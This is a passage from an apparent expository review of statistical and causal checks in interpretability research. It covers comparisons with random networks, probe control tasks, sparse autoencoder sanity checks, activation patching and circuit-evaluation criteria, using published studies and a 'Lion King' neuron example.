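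Interpretability researchers often search far more candidates than this. If someone tested each of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons for a response to *The Lion King* at p < 0.001, about 307 would pass by chance.

### What a null test rules out

A null test runs the same method where the claimed mechanism cannot exist, such as in a dead fish's brain or a network with random weights. It tests the rival explanation that the finding comes from the method, the data or the network's architecture, and would have appeared whatever the model had learned. The share of random networks that give an equally good result estimates how probable the finding is if that explanation is true.

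That is only one part of P(E|not H), the probability of the evidence if the explanation is false. When P(E|not H) was 0.8 in the earlier example, the explanation's probability rose only from 0.3 to 0.34. Suppose that half of the catch-all consists of artefacts that would also appear in a random network, and the other half of different mechanisms that the model did learn. A perfect null test reduces the probability of the evidence to 0 for the first half and leaves it at 0.8 for the second. P(E|not H) is then 0.4, which raises the explanation's probability to about 0.50. Testing more random networks won't raise it further, because they don't contain the rival mechanisms that a trained network might have.

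### Saliency maps and probes

AI researchers learned the value of null tests partly from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised a trained image classifier's weights block by block, from the output down to the input. This eventually erased everything the network had learned, but the saliency method Guided Backpropagation still produced almost the same maps. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should.

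Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. If an explanation of a CT scan stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. Some of the maps looked convincing only because they resembled the picture. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar images.

A probe is also trained itself, so it may learn the answers instead of reading them from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving probes a meaningless control task alongside a real one. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "dog" might always count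 as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. Hewitt and Liang call this 26-point difference the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The second probe could have reached most of its score by memorising, even though it was slightly more accurate on the real task.

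A control task can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that worked by prompting the model, and it scored 74% on random tags. That score made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on a random task must come from the probe alone. The doubt seems justified, since the activations identify the word, which is most of what the control task requires.

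Newer controls often test one specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might score well merely by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat their controls, so position alone can't explain their scores. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1.

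*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the model's activations encode the property. That is reasonable, but the property may already have been present in the words before the network processed them. To test that, a researcher has to randomise the network rather than the labels.

### Film reviews in an untrained BERT

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. In each layer they computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and checked which ones correlated with whether the review was positive. Some did at p < 0.05, without correction for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues left out the correction on purpose, to imitate the salmon study, and don't expect these weak correlations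 to survive it.

A simple probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help here, because the activations really do contain the information. A sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", even if the weights are random.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. Their test has four steps:

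1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits. For a probe, T can be its accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the result, T_obs.
3. Make B randomised copies of the network and apply the whole method to each one from the start, including training a new probe. The B results form the null distribution.
4. Count how many of the copies did at least as well as the trained network, and compute

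$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The added 1s count the trained network as one more draw. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 101, so it would come in the top five slightly less than 5% of the time. This guarantee holds for any number of copies, but a small number limits how low p can go. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

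Méloux and colleagues ran this test with 100 random copies on three probing tasks. On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, so a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have reported a finding at every layer. But no layer could be statistically distinguished from the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the copies did grow in the later layers.

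For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The third task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, using the model Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe after the last random layer still explained 38%. The trained model's final layers beat the random copies by about 25 standard deviations, but Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. The copies presumably differed so little from one another that even a small gain equalled many standard deviations. A low p-value is good evidence that training contributed something, but the size of the gain has to be reported separately.

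### Sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the equivalent test on SAEs, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. For every version, they trained new SAEs on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model with 70 billion parameters described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were ones that activate the feature.

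In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which each word's vector was fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the scoring method doesn't give everything a high score. In the smallest model, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one, so the test was worst at telling trained from random versions in the largest model, which is closest to the models people care about.

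The features suggest why. One feature from a random network responded to "small", another to "papers", and a third to the letters "lat", as in "Dovlatov". A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, and a random network preserves enough about each word to produce one. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how each feature's activity was spread over different words. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single word and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Some trained-model features were both spread over many words and well described, which is much better evidence of learning than a high average score.

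In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions that had some components fixed at, or kept close to, random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on the quality of descriptions, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

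These figures make SAEs look worse than they are. The version that did best on descriptions and editing was not very random, because training could move each feature direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target direction. By comparison, two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these restricted directions have practically no chance of matching an arbitrary true feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

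When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.56. Across all their models and layers, ordinary SAEs did significantly better than the partly random ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing. So SAE training does add something, but less than the usual scores suggest. On detecting concepts, guessing scores 0.50, fixed random directions score 0.69, and training the directions adds only another 0.03.

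The concept test also has the multiple-comparisons problem seen in the dead salmon study. It picks the best single feature for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

### Which null?

"Random" can mean several things, and a claim that survives one null may fail another.

| Null | What it keeps | What a clear win over it rules out |
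|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | That text, architecture and method suffice |
| All weights random except the embeddings | Also the learned word vectors | That the word vectors already contained the finding |
| One block of layers reset | The weights of every other block | That the finding doesn't depend on this block |
| Activations rotated at random | All the information in the activations | That any other set of axes would have done as well |
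| Partly trained checkpoint | What the model had learned by that stage | That earlier learning was enough |
| Random neurons or directions, matched in number and strength | The whole trained model | That any similar group would have had the same effect |

How the network is randomised can change the result. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, randomised copies with matched weight sizes looked more like the trained models than untrained models did. A researcher who used only the untrained models might mistake a difference in weight size for something the model had learned. Resetting one block has a different weakness, because every later block then receives unfamiliar activations and may fail for that reason alone.

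Randomly rotating the activations is a useless null for a linear probe, because rotating the probe's direction to match gives exactly the same score. If R is the rotation, w the probe's direction and h an activation vector, then (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about neurons. If Cammarata is right that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, far fewer of the axes should have one after a random rotation. If just as many did, the neurons would be no more special in this respect than random axes.

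A fully random network is too weak a baseline for testing the Lion King claim. It can't answer the riddle, so removing neurons from it can't change "Scar" to "Simba", and the trained model will look better regardless of what its 18 neurons do. A checkpoint that already solved riddles about other films but not this one would be a much better comparison, if one exists.

The comparison with 18 random neurons is harder to beat, but it may not be entirely fair. If the researchers chose their 18 neurons because removing them changes the answer, those neurons had an advantage over the random ones on that question. Neuroscientists call this the non-independence error, and Bennett and colleagues warn that correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix it. The effect on the original riddle is real, since a network can repeat the same run exactly, but it may shrink when someone rephrases the riddle.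 Researchers can avoid the problem by using some questions to choose neurons and others to measure their effect. Even then, a group can have a larger effect than random neurons without carrying the information attributed to it, as Yavuz's capital-city neurons did.

Limited compute is rarely a good excuse for leaving out a null test. Méloux and colleagues note that several nulls need at most one extra run of the model on the same inputs. SAEs are the main exception because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip per SAE, so 20 random copies would take about 240 hours for a single layer of a small model.

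### Random networks are not empty

Some of these results may be unfair to the methods, because the structure a method finds in a random network may really be there. Adebayo and colleagues themselves point out that random networks contain non-trivial representations, and that an untrained image network can help remove noise from a picture.

Heap and colleagues show how SAEs could give similar results on a random network. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few features from a long list. We can write this as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer with random weights W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but z is the same, so the output is still a sum of a few features. An SAE that recovers z from the random layer has correctly found structure that was already in the input. This argument is exact only for a layer that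 multiplies by a matrix, but their small experiments suggest that random non-linear layers may also preserve such structure, or even add to it.

The data also affect the outcome. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now passed. This makes sense, because if a picture contains only a bird, a map that highlights the bird looks right whether or not the network has learned anything. With two objects, the map has to depend on what the network learned. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest the difference comes from the data, because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, while a useful chess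 concept such as a fork need not be rare.

A positive result in a random network does not necessarily discredit the method, but it does limit what the researcher can claim. Pythia's activations contain information about where places are even when its layers are random. To claim that the model's layers learned to work out where places are, the researcher needs to show that the trained layers give a better result than random ones. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat that improvement as the quantity of interest.

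But the gain over random layers can also be too strict a standard. A trained model might pass along the geographic information already in its embeddings unchanged and use it to answer which of two cities is further north. The probe would show no gain, although the answer depended on that information. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to alter it inside the trained model and see whether the answer changes.

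## Which interventions tell a mechanism from an artefact?

When a researcher alters one part of a model and the answer changes, the alteration caused the change, because nothing else was different. But there are still many possible explanations of what that part does. In an extreme example, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that silencing just three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct turned its replies to simple questions into garbled characters and broken syntax. One of the questions asked for the capital of France, and someone who had tried only that question could have concluded that the three neurons store the answer.

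### What to put in a part's place

Setting a part's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any constant amount that later parts rely on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeroing gave noisy results when they studied how GPT-2 Small does the drink task ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"). They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the part's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever stays the same.

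The choice of prompts to average over therefore matters. Every sentence in the drink task repeats a name, so an average over these sentences would keep the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, which removes that information too.

An average can also be unnatural. If a neuron outputs 0 on half the prompts and 5 on the other half, its average is 2.5, a value it may never take. Resampling avoids this by using the neuron's value on another prompt, which will be 0 or 5. But that value can still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the model's activations. If one part carries "Paris" while the rest of the model is processing a question about Italy, later parts may fail only because they have never received such a mixture.

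An ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that a part is unimportant. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that ablating 50 neurons selected for the grammatical gender of Spanish words caused errors on only 1% of words. Shifting the same neurons towards the other gender caused errors on 49% of words, and for 37% of words the error was the right word in the wrong gender. Presumably the rest of the model still encoded the gender after the ablation.

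The type of error can be more informative than the number of errors. In an example from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to explain what heat does to a rubber band. It got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes when its "language neurons" were silenced, and wrote grammatical sentences with the wrong physics when its "physical reasoning neurons" were silenced. General damage would be unlikely to produce both patterns, although this is a single question.

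### Restoring a part

Patching lets a researcher predict what the new answer will be, and not only that the old one will suffer. Researchers often use it to repair a run that they have deliberately spoiled. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
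2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but one part has its activation from the clean run.

A model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of restoring the part is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

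If LD is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5, so patching the part restored half of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

Restoring a part and removing it can give opposite results. Suppose either A or B is enough to produce the answer. Removing A from a clean run does nothing, but restoring A in a corrupted run repairs the answer. If both are needed, removing A ruins the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't repair it. Someone who runs only one of these experiments can miss A.

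The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors for the key words instead of replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring groups of MLPs after adding noise peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the words, the peak was hardly visible.

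Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks more than the information it is meant to remove. In the drink task, some attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention, but after noise was added, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct these copying heads fully repaired the answer when the corruption was a changed name, but only about half repaired it when the corruption was noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise where possible, though they don't claim that every result obtained with noise is an illusion.

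Which word the researcher replaces even affects the result. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three main name-copying heads, while changing the names at their first mention revealed all three with almost every method. The two changes remove different information, so patching traces different steps in the model's computation.

Probability is a poor measure of patching's effect because some heads make the right answer less likely, and a probability can't fall below zero. In one of the corrupted runs, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, which could fall so little that patching missed one of the two heads known to do this. Patching found both when the effect was measured by logit difference. However, *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) cautions that a change in the scores of two fixed answers does not establish that the model would give a different answer. The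 researcher also has to read what the model writes.

An intervention that repairs a model's behaviour needs controls as much as one that damages it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disabled parts of language models to make their language resemble that of people with aphasia, then tried to undo the impairment by removing a direction from the activations. Removing random directions also undid it, in 21 of 27 attempts for one set of lesions. In some cases, the supposed repair replaced one kind of broken answer with another.

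### Parts that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three of the main name-copying heads from GPT-2 Small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which normally do little or no name-copying, had started to copy the name instead. McGrath and colleagues later found that layers can compensate for damage to earlier ones, and called this the Hydra effect. Méloux and colleagues describe it as overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour.

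A researcher who saw only the 5% fall would conclude that the three heads hardly matter. A researcher could also mistake a backup head that becomes active only after the damage for part of the normal mechanism. Wang and colleagues avoided these mistakes with path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen connections. When they changed only what a head sent directly to the output, the other attention heads received its usual signal and had nothing to compensate for.

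### When is a circuit good enough?

Backup parts are one reason a circuit has to do more than reproduce the model's answers. Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when they ablate everything outside circuit C, M be the whole model, and C∖K be the circuit without a set of parts K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
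- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K in the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every part v in the circuit, there is some K (not containing v) for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so every part matters in at least some conditions.

In the earlier network, neurons A and B both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either is on. The circuit containing only A is faithful if we set B to zero. It is not complete, because removing A leaves the circuit empty while the model still has B. The circuit with both neurons is complete and minimal. Removing B alone does nothing, but removing it after A affects the output, so B belongs in the minimal circuit.

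Wang and colleagues' circuit for the drink task has 26 attention heads. They found that some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the name-copying heads output the remaining name. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1, so it had the better faithfulness score even though it left out more of the mechanism.

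When Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing random sets of heads or whole groups with the same role, the simpler circuit failed and the full circuit passed. But when they searched for sets that would make the full circuit and the model disagree, they found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. Nobody can check every set, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so a circuit that seems complete may only have been tested on easy ones.

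Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to make the model fail. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's name. This supports the proposed algorithm more than it supports the choice of these 26 heads, and they concede that someone could have thought of the trick without the circuit.

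### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Any explanation implies that many changes to the activations should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes those changes and checks whether the model performs as well as before.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a neuron in an XOR network holds only Q ("both inputs are 1"). Q is false for both (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the researcher can run the network on (1, 0) and give the neuron its activation from (0, 0). Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant get their activations from a random input. If the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and the network relies on this count, the swap can change the output, in which case the researcher should reject the explanation.

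Causal scrubbing can reject a circuit that passes when the rest of the network is set to zero. For example, the circuit "A alone" gets every output right if B is always zero. Causal scrubbing instead takes B's value from a random input, so B is sometimes on when X is 0, and the network wrongly outputs 1. These errors show that the explanation that B doesn't matter is wrong.

But passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. The explanation that every part of the model depends on every detail of the input is useless, but it always passes because it only allows an input to be swapped with itself, which changes nothing. Two mistakes in an explanation can also cancel out in the average performance. A researcher should therefore combine causal scrubbing with interchange interventions, which test whether the output changes when the explanation implies that it should.

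### Do published circuits pass?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two belonged to small networks that researchers had built by hand to follow a known algorithm. The other four were circuits that researchers had found in trained networks:

- the drink-task circuit in GPT-2 Small
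- a "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 Small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- an "induction" circuit in a small network, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text
- a "docstring" circuit in another small network, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function

Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

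- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should beat each other about equally often. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit's share of wins to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a randomly added path. Shi and colleagues corrected for the number of connections tested.

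The hand-built circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. Both GPT-2 Small circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the drink-task circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

The same circuits did much better against random ones. Both GPT-2 Small circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. So they contain much of what matters for their tasks, but they are incomplete and include unnecessary parts.

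Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge it by. When they replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, replacing all of the model's activations did less damage on the two GPT-2 Small tasks than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen when they used zeros. Replacing everything may do less damage because it amounts to running the model normally on the other sentence, while replacing only the circuit's activations creates a mixture that no sentence would produce.

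A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the researcher fails to detect a problem, so a test with too little data can pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, so failing a test is stronger evidence against a circuit than passing is for it.

Later work, including the null tests described earlier, has extended the random comparison from circuits to whole networks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one version of a task on other versions. For example, a GPT-2 circuit for the drink task, found using sentences with filler text, had a positive faithfulness score on plain sentences about two people but a negative score on sentences about three. A faithfulness score therefore has to come with a description of the prompts used to measure it.

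### Can patching create the mechanism it finds?

Researchers often patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole part. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_B+(p_A-p_B)\,v$$

where p_A and p_B measure how far each run's activations extend along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the answer in exactly the expected way even though the model doesn't normally use the direction.

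Suppose an MLP has two neurons with activations (h₁, h₂), and only h₂ affects the output. The model answers "Paris" if r + h₂ is positive and "Rome" if it is negative, where r is the contribution of the rest of the model.

| Run | (h₁, h₂) | r | r + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Paris |
| Colosseum | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | Rome |
| Colosseum, patched along v | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | Paris |
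| Colosseum, both neurons patched | (1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | Rome |

The first neuron distinguishes the landmarks but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues would call its direction disconnected. The second could change the answer, but it is zero in both ordinary runs, so its direction is dormant. Let v = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between these directions. The runs differ by √2 along v, so patching adds √2·v, or (1, 1), to the Colosseum's activations. This turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which activates the second neuron and changes the answer to "Paris".

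The model never used h₂ to distinguish the landmarks until the patch activated it. We can tell this from the last row, where patching both neurons completely has no effect. A researcher might still wrongly conclude that v holds the landmark's location.

Distributed Alignment Search is vulnerable to this because it looks for directions that change the output as predicted. Makelov and colleagues used it on the drink task and found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to hold the position of a name, although this layer contributes very little to the task. They expect most MLP layers that lie between two communicating parts to contain such directions. They also found what appears to be a real direction for the same information, and confirmed it with further experiments on how the model uses it.

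Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so researchers who use it can end up rejecting good explanations. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

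The numerical example shows why the definition is hard to apply. We could also describe the two neurons by v and a second direction, u = (1, −1)/√2. Both directions then carry the landmark and their effects on the output cancel, so v isn't dormant. Makelov and colleagues accept that the descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but think it implausible that so many layers contain pairs of real mechanisms that cancel exactly.

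That seems right as a general presumption, but a particular pair might cancel on the tested prompts but not on others, in which case the model would use v. Whoever is right about the definition, if patching a direction changes the answer and patching the whole part doesn't, the researcher has shown that the direction *can* control the answer, but needs more evidence to claim that it normally does.

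### The Lion King neurons

The Lion King demonstration in Cammarata's essay is an ablation with a random control. According to Yavuz, Goodfire has not reported how it decided on 18 neurons or what it replaced their activations with.

Yavuz's study of capital cities shows how much the replacement can matter. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions by choosing between two cities, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons according to how much zeroing them hurt the right answer. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin (the logit difference between the right and wrong options) by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. Two further findings would reassure most researchers. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

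But replacing the 12 activations with their averages had as little effect as swapping in their values from other capital-city questions. The activations were typically about 2.5 in size and differed from their average by only about 0.12, so zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs for this kind of question. One neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

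The second study tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on two-step riddles, including one about *The Lion King*. For each riddle, Yavuz selected one group of 12 neurons to patch with activations from the first-step question and another group to set to zero. Patching typically raised the logit of the intermediate answer (Simba) by 4.1 and lowered that of the final answer (Scar) by 3.7. Zeroing typically lowered the final answer's logit more, by 5.4, but raised the intermediate answer's logit less, by 2.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing raised the intermediate answer's logit by only 0.5.

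So patching pushed the models towards "Simba", while zeroing mainly pushed them away from "Scar". But the models often gave the same answer either way. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing produced the intermediate answer in 8 of 11 riddles, including "Simba" for *The Lion King*. Goodfire removed 18 neurons, which is closer to zeroing than to patching, so the new answer alone can't show that those neurons contain anything about Simba. It would help to know how much the logit of each name changed.

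Yavuz also tested how many of the 12 patched neurons were needed. For the Lion King riddle, as few as four were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba", compared with eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some riddles, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could flip the answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 riddles that the full group could flip in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

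These counts call for some caution because Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their effect on the logits and didn't check what the models would write. The same two neurons appeared in all four of the smallest Lion King subsets that Yavuz did check this way in Qwen, so they may form the core of that group. Alternatives existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's margin was below 4 and in only 4 of 13 where it was higher, but Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

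Patching a group typically removed 1.5 to 1.9 times the whole margin on its own riddle, but only 9% to 18% of it on other riddles. However, on a group's own riddle, activations copied from an unrelated riddle did roughly half as much damage as those from the matching first-step question, so part of the effect didn't depend on the intermediate answer.

The study is small. The models have between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, no model contributed more than 11 riddles, and each question had only one random group for comparison. Yavuz intervened only at the last word of the prompt and chose neurons mostly for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only together. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so the results can't refute the film reading.

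### An order for the checks

Before running any tests, the researcher should settle on the group of parts and write down what the explanation predicts. It makes sense to start with quick checks that could end the investigation, and to leave searches through many combinations until last.

| Check | Rival that a pass removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Measure the effect on new questions and read the full answers | The effect came from selecting lucky parts, or only a score changed |
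| 2. Do the same to many random groups of equal size | Any damage of this size would have done it |
| 3. Replace the parts with their averages and with values from similar questions | The parts supply a constant that every such question needs |
| 4. Patch from an input that should produce a specific new answer, and from one that shouldn't | The patch merely disrupts the old answer |
| 5. Repeat the intervention on unrelated tasks | The parts do a general job |
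| 6. For a direction, patch the whole part as well | The patch activated a dormant pathway |
| 7. Remove the parts together with possible backups, and look for separate groups with the same effect | These parts are only one of several routes |
| 8. For a whole circuit, test completeness and use causal scrubbing | The circuit omits parts or gives them the wrong roles |

A failure doesn't always refute the explanation. For example, substituting averages can leave the answer unchanged because a backup has taken over, so after a failure at the third check, it may be worth trying the seventh before rejecting the explanation. A pass isn't final either, because each check covers only some of the possible prompts, groups or replacements.

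Goodfire has reported the second check for the Lion King neurons, with one random group. The third check is the obvious next experiment, because Yavuz's capital-city neurons failed it. Goodfire could give the 18 neurons their activations from riddles about other films and see whether the model still answers "Scar". If it does, the neurons probably don't carry the information about *The Lion King* that the model needs for the riddle. If the answer changes, the film interpretation remains possible, and the fourth check can test whether the neurons carry information about this particular film or whether activations from another film merely disrupt the model.

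## Can an explanation be graded without a rival?

Each check proposed for the Lion King neurons tests the film reading against a particular rival. A researcher who has run out of rivals could instead ask how good the explanation is in its own right. For this purpose, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists explanatory virtues, properties that the paper treats as reliable signs of truth. The list draws on several traditions in the philosophy of science and includes a formula for most of the virtues.

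### The virtues of one circuit

Wang and colleagues' explanation of the drink task is a circuit of 26 attention heads. We can call this explanation E, the results used to build it x_old, and the results nobody had at the time x_new.

- **Accuracy** is P(x_old | E), the probability of the old results if E is true.
- **Precision** is the average of log P(x | E) over the results to expect if E is true. "Removing these heads will make the model answer John" is more precise than "removing these heads will change the answer".
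- **Unification** is the average of log [P(x | E) / ∏P(xᵢ | E)], or how much more probable E makes several results together than separately. Suppose E gives a 50% chance that repeating both names will confuse the model, but implies that if this works for Mary and John, it works for Tom and Anna too. Both successes together then have a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25, a gain of one bit.
- **Simplicity** has three measures. Parsimony counts the entities in the explanation, conciseness is its length in bits given what we already know, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it.
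- **Fruitfulness** is P(x_new | E). The circuit earned some when Wang and colleagues used it to design a sentence that made the model prefer the wrong name.
- An explanation is **hard to vary** if it is at a local maximum of log P(x_old | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity. No small edit should then improve the balance between fit and complexity. The drink-task circuit probably fails, since Shi and colleagues could shrink it with little loss.

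Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They also require an explanation to be falsifiable.

### Which virtues work with only one explanation?

The framework addresses the question "Given two competing explanatory theories, which should we prefer?" To answer it, we only need to know which theory scores higher. With a single theory, we need to know how high a score is high enough, and the formulas don't set that threshold.

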